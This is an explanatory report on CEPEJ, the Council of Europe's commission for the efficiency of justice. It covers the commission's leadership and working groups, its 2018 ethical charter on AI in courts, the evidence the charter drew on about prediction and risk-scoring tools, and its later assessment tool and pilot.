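# CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's justice efficiency commission, and its ethical charter on AI in courts

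## What CEPEJ is and who leads it

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ, from its French name) is an expert body of the Council of Europe. It measures how well Europe's courts work, writes guidance for the people who run them, and helps governments that ask. In December 2018 it adopted its European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems ("the Charter"), the first European text of ethical principles for AI in courts. CEPEJ has since added a panel of AI advisers, a questionnaire for checking court systems against the Charter, and a public register of the AI tools that courts use. None of this is binding law, so its influence depends a good deal on who backs it and how they reach their decisions.

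### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. Article 6 of its central treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, guarantees a fair trial within a reasonable time. The member states set up the European Court of Human Rights in 1959 to deal with alleged violations of the Convention. The court's president is now Mattias Guyomar of France, according to the ECHR's *The Court elects two Section Presidents* (2026).

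The European Union is separate from the Council of Europe. All 27 EU members also belong to the Council, as do countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Ukraine and Azerbaijan. People regularly confuse CEPEJ with the European Commission, the EU's executive, because their names are similar. Unlike CEPEJ, the European Commission can propose EU legislation and take a member state to court for breaking it.

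According to the abridged report of CEPEJ's *46th plenary meeting* (2026), members welcomed continued cooperation with the European Commission on three annual studies of judicial systems in the EU, the Western Balkans and the "Eastern Partnership" countries (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine). All three studies use CEPEJ's evaluation method. EU institutions also have observer seats in CEPEJ's working groups.

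### Founding and tasks

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, founded CEPEJ on 18 September 2002 through the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)12 establishing the European Commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ)* (2002). An appendix to the resolution contains CEPEJ's statute. CEPEJ aims to make justice systems work better, so that people can enforce their rights effectively, and to help states apply the Council of Europe's existing legal instruments on fair and efficient justice. The resolution's principles also include promoting information technology to ease access to justice and speed up proceedings, which was broad enough to cover AI in 2018, when CEPEJ adopted its AI charter.

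Most of CEPEJ's work has little to do with AI. Since 2004 it has run a regular evaluation of the member states' judicial systems, and the cycle has now become annual instead of biennial, as the UIHJ (2026) noted after a February meeting. (The UIHJ is the International Union of Judicial Officers, which represents bailiffs and similar professions. It is an observer at CEPEJ and publishes accounts of the meetings.) Two of CEPEJ's indicators recur throughout these evaluations:

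- Clearance Rate = (resolved cases ÷ incoming cases) × 100
- Disposition Time = (pending cases ÷ resolved cases) × 365

Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases in a year, resolves 900 and has 450 pending at the end. Its Clearance Rate is 90%, so its backlog is growing. Its Disposition Time, the estimated time it would need to resolve the pending cases at its present pace, is about 183 days.

CEPEJ also sends specialists to individual countries, but only when a state asks. Under CEPEJ's *Revised rules of procedure* (2014), a team normally consists of three specialists and a member of the secretariat. The host country sees the names beforehand and may object to them, and it must agree to the visit. This fits the statute, under which CEPEJ "shall not be a supervisory or monitoring body". The statute provides for no inspections without consent, no complaints procedure and no sanctions.

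### What force its texts have

CEPEJ's texts are soft law, meaning that they are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding. The statute lets CEPEJ draw up reports, statistics, surveys of best practice, guidelines, action plans and opinions, but not treaties or other legal instruments for the member states. If CEPEJ thinks a new instrument is needed, it can suggest the subject to one of the Council of Europe's steering committees, which may then draft a text. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to adopt it.

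CEPEJ adopted the Charter in its own name, and a court that departs from it does not break international law by that fact alone. If a state writes the principles into its legislation, or a ministry puts them into a contract with a software supplier, the statute or contract makes them binding.

CEPEJ standards can also affect states less directly, through the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On 3 December 2026, at the launch of CEPEJ's latest evaluation report, President Guyomar said that the Court refers to CEPEJ standards in its judgments, according to the ECHR's *Court President speaks at launch of CEPEJ evaluation report “European Judicial Systems”* (2026). A state must comply with a final judgment against it, so a standard can have more effect when judges use it to decide what a fair trial requires. The remark was general, however, and the Court's notice doesn't mention the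 Charter or AI, or name any judgment. When the Court does refer to a CEPEJ text, the state is bound by the Convention as the judges interpret it, and the CEPEJ text serves as supporting material.

Contact between CEPEJ and the European Court of Human Rights has become closer. Their Bureaus met for the first time on 7 September 2026, with AI and ethical principles on the agenda, according to the ECHR's *Meeting between the Bureaus of the Court and the CEPEJ* (2026). CEPEJ's statute also requires it to give the Court an opinion on request.

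### How a text on AI is made

A CEPEJ text starts as an item in the work programme. CEPEJ currently has an action plan for 2026–2029 and a more detailed activity programme for 2026–2027. The UIHJ (2025) reported that the Bureau, made up of CEPEJ's four elected officers, met all the working groups in Malta in October 2025 to settle the main lines of the action plan before the December plenary. The activity programme then shapes each working group's mandate.

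Working groups draft CEPEJ's texts. The group on the quality of justice (GT-QUAL) prepared the Charter, but texts on AI now come mainly from the group on cyberjustice and artificial intelligence (GT-CYBERJUST). Cyberjustice is the use of digital technology in courts and their administration. Each group has at most six members whose expenses are paid. Under the rules of procedure, CEPEJ as a whole appoints them, but in practice the Bureau chooses them. According to the minutes of CEPEJ's *44ème réunion du Bureau* (2026), held online on 12 January 2026, CEPEJ's members had put forward a large number of candidates, and the Bureau weighed geography, gender, competence and experience before fixing the lists for 2026–2027.

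Each group also has scientific experts, whom the Bureau appoints in a personal capacity. They attend only when an agenda item requires their knowledge. Deputies stand in for absent members. Professional associations also attend as observers, including those of lawyers, administrative judges, court clerks and bailiffs in GT-CYBERJUST.

The six members of GT-CYBERJUST come from Hungary, Spain, Finland, Slovenia, Germany and the Netherlands. Three work in justice ministries, and the others work for a national courts administration, a supreme court's computing centre and a council for the judiciary. Three of the six are judges. The group was scheduled to meet twice in 2026, for two days in March and two in October, so much of the drafting has to happen between meetings.

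CEPEJ's secretariat consists of Council of Europe staff provided by the Secretary General. They prepare and circulate the documents, as a rule at least two weeks before a meeting. Muriel Décot is Executive Secretary. In February 2026 Christel Schurrer was Co-Secretary and secretary of the evaluation group. The UIHJ's *40th CEPEJ GT QUAL meeting in Copenhagen* (2026) names Clémence Bouquemont as secretary of GT-QUAL. The Bureau coordinates the groups and drafts the plenary's agenda, but does not adopt guidelines or charters itself.

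That power belongs to the plenary, the meeting of all CEPEJ members, which is normally held twice a year. Each member state appoints an expert with in-depth knowledge of how justice systems work. A quorum is a majority of the delegations, or 24 if all 46 states have a delegation. Elections require more than half of the votes cast, and changes to the rules of procedure require a two-thirds majority, but the rules set no special threshold for a text such as the Charter. The statute also does not require the Committee of Ministers to approve CEPEJ's guidelines afterwards.

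Governments choose CEPEJ's experts, and many of them are officials. The participants listed for the June 2026 plenary include a Croatian state secretary, a head of unit from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice and the director of the Danish court administration, as well as supreme court judges from Bosnia and Herzegovina and Georgia. CEPEJ also admits observers, including Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See.

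The verbs in the plenary's reports indicate how settled each item is. At Šibenik in Croatia on 18 and 19 June 2026, the members "adopted" two texts from GT-CYBERJUST, a model technology curriculum for judges and a second report on the use of AI in the judiciary. Both are finished CEPEJ documents. The members only "took note" of a concept paper for a different charter, on users' trust and human-centred justice, which GT-QUAL is still developing. They "encouraged the possibility" of setting up a planned observatory for AI in justice, and suggested that the secretariat write to all members about the support, particularly financial, that it might require.

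### The president and the Bureau

The plenary elects the president, the vice-president and up to two other Bureau members by secret ballot. Each serves a two-year term and can be re-elected once. Every president so far has served for four years.

| President | Country | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Eberhard Desch | Germany | 2003–2006 |
| Fausto de Santis | Italy | 2007–2010 |
| John Stacey | United Kingdom | 2011–2014 |
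| Georg Stawa | Austria | 2015–2018 |
| Ramin Gurbanov | Azerbaijan | 2019–2022 |
| Francesco Depasquale | Malta | since January 2023 |

Georg Stawa was president of CEPEJ when its plenary adopted the Charter in December 2018. At the same meeting, the plenary elected Ramin Gurbanov to succeed him. Gurbanov took over in January 2019 and led CEPEJ for the Charter's first four years. Stawa was still Austria's member of CEPEJ in June 2026.

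Francesco Depasquale is a judge of Malta's superior courts. The vice-president, Ivan Crnčec, is state secretary in Croatia's justice ministry. The other two Bureau members are Sonya Djemni-Wagner, an advocate general at the French Court of Cassation, and Seçkin Koçer, a judge who heads a department in Türkiye's Ministry of Justice. The plenary unanimously re-elected all four in December 2024, after their first two-year mandate, for a period that CEPEJ (2024) gave as 2025–2027.

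Their second mandate was therefore due to end around the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2026. No election result was available on 5 December, so the names given here are those of the office-holders at the June 2026 plenary and are likely to be out of date soon. Depasquale has already been re-elected once, the maximum under the 2014 rules, so the next president will be someone else unless CEPEJ has amended them. Under the same rules, the other three cannot be re-elected to their present posts, but the rules do not prevent a vice-president from standing for president.

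### The working groups and their chairs

CEPEJ has four standing working groups. Their chairs in June 2026 were as follows.

| Working group | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| GT-EVAL | Evaluation of judicial systems | Jaša Vrabec (Slovenia) |
| GT-QUAL | Quality of justice | João Arsénio de Oliveira (Portugal) |
| GT-EFF | Effectiveness of judicial proceedings | Ivan Crnčec (Croatia) |
| GT-CYBERJUST | Cyberjustice and artificial intelligence | Jeannette Verspui (Netherlands) |

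Two of the four chairs are new, and older documents give other names. The UIHJ's *46th plenary meeting of the CEPEJ* (2026) explains that GT-EFF replaced the SATURN group on judicial time management. Giacomo Oberto, Secretary-General of the International Association of Judges, chaired SATURN and was still reporting on its work to the plenary of 4 and 5 December 2025, according to the association's *IAJ’s Secretary-General Report before the 45th Plenary Assembly of the CEPEJ* (2025). GT-EFF has a wider brief that includes court workload, case backlogs and the enforcement of judgments.

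Verspui succeeded Maria-Giuliana Civinini, a former president of the court of Pisa, at GT-CYBERJUST. Verspui had already presented the group's progress in Civinini's place at the Malta meeting in October 2025. Civinini remains with the group as a scientific expert. Verspui heads the strategy department of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary and is a senior judge at the District Court of Gelderland.

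The Bureau and the working groups share members. Depasquale and Crnčec both sit on GT-EFF, and Koçer belongs to GT-EVAL and chairs a temporary group on judges' work-life balance. The rules of procedure have no provision on how a working group gets its chair, and the Bureau's January list of members doesn't mark any of them as chair.

The Charter came from GT-QUAL, but GT-CYBERJUST now brings most AI documents to the plenary. Both groups help steer CEPEJ's panel of AI specialists.

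### The AI Advisory Board

The Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board (AIAB) is a panel of five experts. The plenary created it at its 38th meeting, in Malta on 27 June 2022, to strengthen CEPEJ's expertise and help put the Charter into practice. The board has a two-year term. According to CEPEJ, GT-CYBERJUST and GT-QUAL steer the board, which reports to them regularly.

The board follows new AI applications in the justice sector and validates the information on them before it goes into the Resource Centre, CEPEJ's public register. It also gives guidance on putting the Charter's five principles into practice. This work led to the Assessment Tool, CEPEJ's set of questions for checking a court AI system. The board also advises the working groups on new strategies for AI in justice. Its role is advisory, and it cannot adopt texts. When it validates a register entry, it validates the information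 in the entry and does not certify that the system complies with the Charter.

The Bureau appoints the members. For the 2024–2025 mandate it issued a call for expressions of interest and chose:

- Katie Marie Atkinson (United Kingdom)
- Morgan Briggs (United Kingdom)
- Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez (Spain)
- Matthieu Quiniou (France)
- Marek Świerczyński (Poland)

This board first met on 13 May 2024 and met in February 2025 to finalise CEPEJ's first report on the use of AI in the judiciary. CEPEJ's page on the board does not list the members of the first mandate, which began in 2022.

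The page lists no chair either. No document identifies any of the five as chair of the board, though Świerczyński moderated the session on AI and ethics at the December 2024 plenary (UIHJ, 2024).

The present membership is also uncertain. The 2024–2025 mandate has run out, and CEPEJ's page lists no members for 2026–2027. The plenary evidently expects the board to continue, since the plan it discussed in June 2026 would bring the board into the proposed observatory together with the Resource Centre and the European Cyberjustice Network. The secretariat should be able to confirm whether the Bureau has reappointed the five members, replaced them or left the seats empty until the observatory takes shape.

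## What the 2018 Charter asks of AI in courts

The five principles fill only six pages of CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018). Four appendices follow: a long study of AI in courts as of 2018, a list of uses sorted by how far courts should encourage them, a glossary and a checklist. The principles are the part that CEPEJ "formally adopts" in the introduction. The appendices contain most of the reasoning behind the principles, and some demands that are stricter than the principles.

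### Who wrote it, and for whom

GT-QUAL prepared the Charter. In April 2018 CEPEJ surveyed its members and civil society online about AI in courts, but few replied, so the experts had to compile their inventory from published literature. CEPEJ also held a study session on 27 June and took part in a conference in Riga on 27 September. The plenary adopted the Charter in Strasbourg on 3 and 4 December.

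Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Court of Appeal of Rennes, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL), prepared the appended study. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge who sat on the Council of Europe's data protection committee, contributed to it. Francesco Contini, Francesco De Santis, Jean Lassègue, Dory Reiling and Aleš Završnik, whose fields ranged from court administration and human rights procedure to philosophy and criminology, helped to refine it. Ronsin's court had tested prediction software, and Lampos had co-written a paper on an experiment in predicting judgments; the study is critical of both. It draws heavily on France, which accounts for four of the eight products in its inventory and most of its discussion of open data.

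CEPEJ addressed the Charter to the public and private bodies that design or deploy tools for processing judicial decisions and data, and to the public decision-makers who legislate for, audit or use such tools. In a presentation note of 4 December, CEPEJ (2018) added legal professionals. The Charter covers machine learning "or any other methods deriving from data science", and it also applies outside the courts, to products that companies sell to insurers and law firms. Several of the duties exist to benefit litigants, although the Charter is not addressed to them.

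### Principle 1: respect for fundamental rights

Any processing of judicial decisions and data must have a clear purpose and comply with the European Convention on Human Rights and with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. A tool that resolves disputes, assists judges or guides the public must not undermine judges' independence, access to a judge or the right to a fair trial. The right to a fair trial includes equality of arms (each side has a fair chance to put its case) and the adversarial process (each side can see and answer what may influence the court).

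CEPEJ prefers, but does not require, that designers build rules against violations into a system from the design and training stages onwards. It set no test for whether a designer has succeeded.

The study appended to the Charter describes two protections for the parties that the principle itself does not spell out. If a court uses a compensation scale calculated by software, the parties need to know how many decisions it is based on, where those decisions came from and how representative they are, so that they can dispute the scale before a judge. In a criminal trial, the person concerned should be able to challenge an algorithm's scientific validity, weightings and errors whenever a judge is considering using it.

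### Principle 2: non-discrimination

Methods that sort people into groups can reveal or repeat existing discrimination. Public and private bodies must ensure that their methods do not reproduce or aggravate discrimination, or lead to "deterministic" uses, in which a person's group or background determines what officials expect of them. Designers and courts must take particular care when a system relies "directly or indirectly" on sensitive data. CEPEJ's list includes ethnic origin, health, beliefs, sexual orientation and socio-economic background. A system can rely on such data indirectly by using a postcode, which can be a proxy for several of these characteristics.

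Once someone has identified discrimination, those responsible must consider measures to limit it or, if possible, neutralise it, but the Charter doesn't require them to withdraw the tool. The Charter also doesn't define how to measure discrimination. It leaves open whether a risk score must be equally reliable for every group or must make each kind of error at the same rate in every group, and a designer often can't achieve both. It gives litigants no express right to see results broken down by group. CEPEJ does encourage the use of machine learning to detect and combat discrimination.

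### Principle 3: quality and security

This principle is aimed mainly at designers. They should draw on the knowledge of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and social scientists, preferably in mixed teams that work in short design cycles. Court decisions fed into a learning algorithm should come from certified sources and remain unmodified until the algorithm uses them. The process must be traceable, so an auditor can confirm that no one has altered a decision's content or meaning. Models must be able to run in a secure environment.

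The principle's heading calls for "intangible data", which makes little sense in English. The phrase probably comes from French, where *intangible* means "not to be altered", and the explanation under the heading fits that meaning.

The Charter doesn't say who certifies a source. A court also has to reconcile the ban on modification with removing names, which the appended study recommends for privacy. The sensible reading is that a court may remove names if it records the change and leaves the meaning of the decision intact. These rules protect litigants indirectly, because a tool trained on altered or badly chosen decisions may mislead the judge.

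### Principle 4: transparency, impartiality and fairness

The Charter requires a balance between the developer's intellectual property and the need for transparency, impartiality and fairness when a tool may have legal consequences or significantly affect people's lives. Of the Charter's principles, this one leaves the most room for interpretation. It applies to the whole chain of design and operation, including the selection of the training data.

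CEPEJ described several ways to balance transparency with developers' intellectual property. A developer can publish the source code and documentation, or explain in plain language what the system does, how well it performs and how it can go wrong. Independent experts can audit or certify the system. A footnote quotes a compromise from an earlier Council of Europe study, under which companies would keep their code private but disclose the variables, the goal the algorithm optimises for and information about the training data. A supplier could thus keep its code closed, publish a clear notice and argue that it has complied, so a court that wants more disclosure should require it in the contract.

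The Charter is inconsistent about outside checks. Its introduction calls it "essential" that independent external experts assess and certify the processing, but the principle itself says that authorities or experts "could" do so. The study goes further than either and calls for "total transparency".

### Principle 5: "under user control"

The word "user" covers two different people. The first is the judge or other justice professional, who must be able at any moment to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result because of the features of the case. The second is the litigant. Someone must tell litigants, in clear language:

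- whether the tool's proposed solution is binding
- what other options they have
- that they have a right to legal advice and to go to court
- whether AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings.

Litigants may also object and have their case heard directly by a court within the meaning of Article 6. This is the most specific protection in the Charter, but its scope is unclear. "Any prior processing" could include a search engine that a judge used for ten minutes, or software that assigned the case to a chamber. The Charter doesn't specify whether an objection would stop uses of that kind or only machine-generated decisions and proposals. Courts should also offer computer literacy programmes when they introduce a system, and let justice professionals debate it.

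### Which uses to encourage

CEPEJ sorted uses of AI into four classes in the Charter's second appendix.

| Class | Uses | Reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Case-law search; chatbots and document templates that help people find and use the law; analysis of court activity to plan staff and budgets | Better search complements keywords. Chatbots must not replace people. Judges should help interpret court statistics. |
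| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Compensation scales in civil disputes; support for mediation and other alternatives to trial; online dispute resolution; locating crime | Averages mislead without a relevant sample. Litigants need a trained third party and a real route to court. Police find more crime where software sends them, which then reinforces the software. |
| To be considered after further scientific studies | Profiling judges; anticipating court decisions | A judge's figures may reflect the area or the caseload. Word frequencies don't reveal the reasons for a decision. |
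| To be considered with the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases; the "quantity-based norm" | Criminal profiling has discriminatory and deterministic effects. A mass of earlier decisions cannot replace the law. |

The "quantity-based norm" means showing a judge what all other judges have decided and tying the judge's choice to those decisions. The experts feared that case law would stop developing and that a majority of lower-court decisions would come to outweigh supreme court rulings.

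The entries in the last class are harsher than its name, which suggests narrow permission. CEPEJ wrote that the quantity-based norm "should be rejected" and that an approach more respectful of European standards must replace criminal profiling. It made one exception, for systems that gather information faster for probation services and leave the assessment to people.

Under the 2018 Charter, a system's purpose and who sees its output matter more than its technique. Detailed statistics on a judge's work could be encouraged if only that judge uses them, but a law firm's use of the same figures amounts to profiling. The Charter lists insurers' prediction tools among the possible uses because they steer customers towards settlement, although CEPEJ added that such systems "cannot be considered as impartial and reliable".

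### Published decisions and the profiling of judges

Prediction and profiling both need large collections of judgments, so the experts gave much of their study to open data, meaning structured databases of decisions that anyone can download and process. A website where the public can only read judgments one at a time does not meet this definition. When CEPEJ asked states about their policies, only five said they had no open data policy for judicial decisions in 2016, but the experts listed seven countries whose answers had confused open data with public access.

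The names and addresses of parties and witnesses must not appear in published decisions. Removing them does not make a judgment anonymous, because a reader can often identify the people involved by combining the remaining details with other databases. Data protection law therefore still applies.

Whether to publish judges' names is a harder question. Article 6 of the Convention generally requires a judgment to identify the judges who gave it, so that the parties can check that the court was lawful and impartial. The experts argued that this duty does not extend to downloadable databases. Companies could combine the names with material from social networks to guess a judge's politics or religion, and firms that could afford the analysis could steer their cases to favourable courts. The experts first suggested weighing the matter by type of case and level of court, but in their final chapter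 they proposed prohibiting the names of professionals in raw public databases. They accepted that national traditions differ. In Switzerland, for example, judges are elected, and publishing their names serves accountability.

The objection to profiling judges is also statistical. In France, some legal technology companies had used the names of presiding judges to calculate how often each one rejected appeals against orders to leave the country, and commentators took the differences as evidence of bias. But a court beside a large detention centre hears different cases from one that sees such appeals occasionally. The presiding judge is also only one member of a panel, and may have been outvoted. Similarly, a family court that usually places children with their mothers may be responding to parents' working hours, income or local childcare. A table of outcomes can't show bias because it doesn't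 separate bias from these other causes.

### The evidence available in 2018

The experts found no judges in Council of Europe states who used predictive software daily, so they relied on a few trials and experiments.

The best known of these is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used 584 English-language cases on torture, fair trial and private life, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They removed the section that announces the outcome, counted phrases of one to four words and grouped related phrases into topics. A classifier then learned how strongly each of these features pointed to a violation. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The best combination of features was right 79% of the time on average, compared with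 50% for guessing.

The main objection is that the Court wrote the input. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the original applications or the parties' briefs, so they used the published judgments. The most useful single section was the "circumstances of the case", which the Court drafts and could have worded to suit the outcome. They acknowledged this but replied that the Court mostly takes its facts from national courts and that the parties rarely dispute them. The sample also left out nearly all failed applications. In 2015 the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications.

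Ronsin, Lampos and their colleagues concluded that the model had matched words to decisions already taken, and could not forecast a case from an applicant's raw account. They overstated one detail when they wrote that the model's material came largely from the judges' reasoning. The model was least accurate, at 62%, when it used the legal section, although 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. Their objection still applies to the statement of the facts, which the Court also wrote.

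In spring 2017 the French appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested how useful judges would find software that analysed civil, social and commercial decisions from all French appeal courts. The aim was to reduce unjustified differences in awards. Artificial Lawyer's *French Magistrates See ‘No Additional Value’ in Predictive Legal AI* (2017) identified the supplier as Predictice and carried the French statement on the trial, which said that the approach was modern but that the product needed marked improvement and added nothing to the research tools judges already had. According to the Charter's study, the software also produced "aberrant" results because it mistook words that merely occurred in a judgment for the factors that decided it.

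This evidence is thin. The study gives no error rate or number of cases. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, say the trial lasted about three months, and they interviewed four judges, half of those who took part. The press had reported a failure. Licoppe and Dumoulin found that the software departed less from existing practice than its promoters or the press had suggested, since judges already used templates and reference scales. They also found that it revived an old tension between judges' autonomy and outside control. The trial is evidence against one early product, but it is little evidence about prediction in general.

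For criminal justice, the experts focused mainly on COMPAS, an American program that uses 137 questions to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were more likely than their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend had more often received low scores. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk predictions were correct equally often for both groups.

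Both sides can be right when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A score labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and 80% of its high-risk labels are correct in each. It will wrongly label 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group (20%), but only 40 of the 800 in the second (5%). The study mentions this conflict in a footnote. Its main text describes the finding less precisely, as a prediction that black people were twice as likely to reoffend, so the footnote is the better source for citing the Charter on COMPAS.

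HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, was the only comparable European system the experts found. Durham Police in England developed it with Cambridge University, using police records from 2008 to 2012 and about thirty factors, including postcode and gender. In tests begun in 2013, it was reportedly 98% effective at predicting low risk and 88% at predicting high risk, but the study gives no overall accuracy or results by group. The case against HART was therefore based less on measured harm than on its inputs, criticism from the campaign group Big Brother Watch and the analogy with COMPAS.

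Later research has strengthened the doubts about forecasting. Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling reported in 2020 that accuracy on Strasbourg cases fell to between 58% and 68% when a model had to predict later judgments from earlier ones. However, the study's account of what software can do with legal text is out of date because of modern language models.

### Criticisms of the wording and scope

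The principles are hard to apply when deciding whether to approve an AI system for a court, because they contain no thresholds and many of the safeguards depend on "should" or "could". The JUDGEASSIST researchers evidently see a gap, since their project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, promises the "first analytical framework" for evaluating AI that assists judicial decisions. In the Charter's defence, CEPEJ was writing for 47 member states with different legal systems, and could leave the detail to other texts. *Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (Ai) in the Judiciary* (Franguloiu, 2024) describes an approach that includes precise provisions in national legislation, and CEPEJ has since produced its own Assessment Tool. These texts address the problem for courts that use them, but courts that rely on the Charter alone still lack the detail.

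Enforcement is weaker still. The Charter is soft law, and CEPEJ called it only "desirable" that organisations review their own compliance and explain any gaps. Independent authorities "could" assess how widely the principles have been adopted, but the text appoints none. The experts defended this in 2018 by arguing that legislation alone would be futile because digital technology crosses borders. That argument looks less persuasive now that binding AI law exists. A better defence is that CEPEJ had no power to impose sanctions and described the Charter as a "first step" in its 2020 feasibility study, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*.

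The Charter contains little about judges' own duties. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) examines them by reading the Charter alongside the Bangalore Principles, an international code of judicial conduct. CEPEJ left judges free to depart from a tool's result but did not expressly require them to check it. Article 6 arguably already obliges them to decide independently. Yet CEPEJ's experts warned that judges take on extra responsibility when they go against an algorithm, and may hesitate to do so where they face election or have weak protection in disciplinary proceedings. In those systems, the formal freedom to depart from a result may not be enough.

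The Charter also predates generative AI. Its classes of use don't include software that drafts judgments, summarises files or translates evidence, all of which a court might now want to buy. The rule on certified, unmodified sources suits a model trained on a court's own decisions, but a court could hardly verify compliance for a general language model trained on vast amounts of other text. Most of the remaining duties apply regardless of the technique. A judge must still be free to reject a machine's draft, and a litigant must still be told that AI has processed the case. CEPEJ addressed generative AI in separate guidelines adopted in December 2025, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux*.

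## How to check a court AI system against the Charter

CEPEJ took five years to turn its principles into a form that an official can fill in. The current version, the Assessment Tool, is a set of 29 questions that CEPEJ adopted in December 2023 and revised in June 2025. A court checking a system today should start with this tool. The earlier documents explain why the process doesn't end in a certificate.

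### What became of certification

Users rate how far a system integrates each principle, using the checklist appended to the Charter. CEPEJ specified that completing the checklist does not amount to a label or certification.

In June 2019 CEPEJ's plenary instructed GT-QUAL to keep studying whether to certify AI products for courts, according to the terms of reference for the work. Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister who later joined the AI Advisory Board, wrote the feasibility study, which the plenary adopted on 8 December 2020. He considered assessment by suppliers, CEPEJ, approved outside bodies and monitoring software. He also outlined a combined approach in which suppliers would first assess their own products, approved bodies could test security, and CEPEJ would focus on human rights. His model for a certification department was the Council of Europe's directorate for the quality of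 medicines.

CEPEJ's study favoured mandatory certification for courts but identified a serious risk. If a certified system stopped complying and nobody noticed, both the certificate and the decisions of judges who had used the system would come into question. This is more likely with a system that keeps learning, because it can change after it has been assessed.

The working group presented a certification roadmap in June 2021, but CEPEJ postponed the decision after discussions with the European Commission, which had just proposed the EU's AI Act. On 8 and 9 December 2021 the plenary adopted a revised roadmap, in which CEPEJ (2021) dropped the "fully-fledged labelling initiative". The EU was planning compulsory certification for high-risk AI, including AI in justice, and the Council of Europe was exploring a treaty of its own. CEPEJ therefore doubted that a separate label would add much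 or be sustainable. Instead, it chose an assessment tool, a pilot project, an advisory board, a public register and training.

The revised roadmap still offered a conformity label to programs that had gone through the Assessment Tool and published the results. The tool itself includes no such label, so a supplier that advertises a "CEPEJ-certified" product is claiming a status that this procedure cannot give.

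### Who fills in the form, and when

Alexandra Tsvetkova and Quiniou developed CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* for the AI Advisory Board. The plenary adopted it on 4 and 5 December 2023. The version to use is dated 5 June 2025.

CEPEJ intended the form for officials who buy software for judicial bodies and for managers who supervise its development. They should complete the form before buying or building a system, and can use the form again when they update it. A court may also ask a supplier to complete the form in a tender. Suppliers have an interest in giving favourable answers, so the court should verify the answers and make them part of the contract. CEPEJ recommends discussing the result in a supervisory group, whoever fills in the form.

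### The questions and the evidence

Most questions require a tick and sometimes a short description, but no supporting documents. The evidence column below therefore includes material the form does not require. It draws partly on tests proposed in the 2020 feasibility study.

| Part of the form | Subjects | Useful evidence | Answers that should make a court reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (questions 1–4) | Developer, area of use, problem to solve, context | Written specification; list of case types | The problem or context is unclear |
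| Fundamental rights (5–12) | Profiling, human alternative, legal grounds, advantage to one side, sensitive data, detention | Searches by judge's name; a test of the opt-out; sample outputs | The system makes decisions but can't justify them in law |
| Non-discrimination (13) | Bias audits, causes and remedies | Error rates by group; repeat runs that change only a name or address | The cause of a bias is unknown, or nobody has acted on the risk |
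| Quality and security (14–20) | Outside models, data sources, alteration, storage, staff expertise | Data inventory; change logs; security certificate | Unjustified, uncertified data is unavoidable; no safeguards against alteration or for secure storage |
| Transparency (21–24) | Access to code and data, clarity of criteria and records | Contractual audit rights; plain-language description | Code or data can't be audited, and this threatens a fair trial or equality of arms |
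| User control (25–29) | Notice, errors, guides, training | Screenshots; measured error rates; training records | None |

Only nine of the form's 29 questions can lead to the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system", so a form without that warning does not show that the system complies with the Charter. An official can report that litigants have no human alternative, or that the system makes it easier to profile judges, without receiving the warning. About profiling, CEPEJ only asks what safeguards the court plans. Question 26 covers erroneous or misleading results but sets no acceptable error rate.

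In Question 12, CEPEJ goes further than the Charter and asks whether software used in detention decisions encourages release and alternatives to prison. The aim may be humane, but software designed to favour one outcome is in tension with the judicial independence that the first principle protects.

A completed form records what a court knew and which risks it considered. It doesn't prove that the answers are true, that the system is accurate or that its use is lawful. The form has no score or pass mark, and CEPEJ has no procedure for approving completed forms. Members of the Advisory Board have described its scope differently. Świerczyński's *Operationalizing the European Ethical Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2024) calls it "comprehensive", while CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more accurately calls it a "low threshold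 starting point" for a full human rights assessment.

### The 2024 pilot

Justice bodies in four countries tried the form in 2024. Spain and Estonia assessed transcription systems, Italy a program that assigns criminal cases, and France software that removes names from judgments. Quiniou (2025) concluded in *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* that participants could use the form without difficulty and found it a useful complement to their earlier checks.

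This is modest support, partly because Quiniou had co-written the tool, so the evaluation was not independent. All four systems carried limited risk and were already in use or being introduced, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether the form would stop a bad purchase or work for software that proposes judgments.

Estonia's answers also exposed a flaw in the form's layout. Nobody had audited the Estonian system for bias, but the respondent knew that it had trouble with some dialects because the training data was unrepresentative. The follow-up questions on bias are only for those who have carried out an audit, so an official who followed the instructions strictly would have had nowhere to report the problem.

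Quiniou recommended testing high-risk systems and perhaps separating the questions by risk or use. The Advisory Board also discussed an online form that would skip irrelevant questions. The June 2025 revision still has 29 questions in a single document.

### An invented example: removing names from judgments

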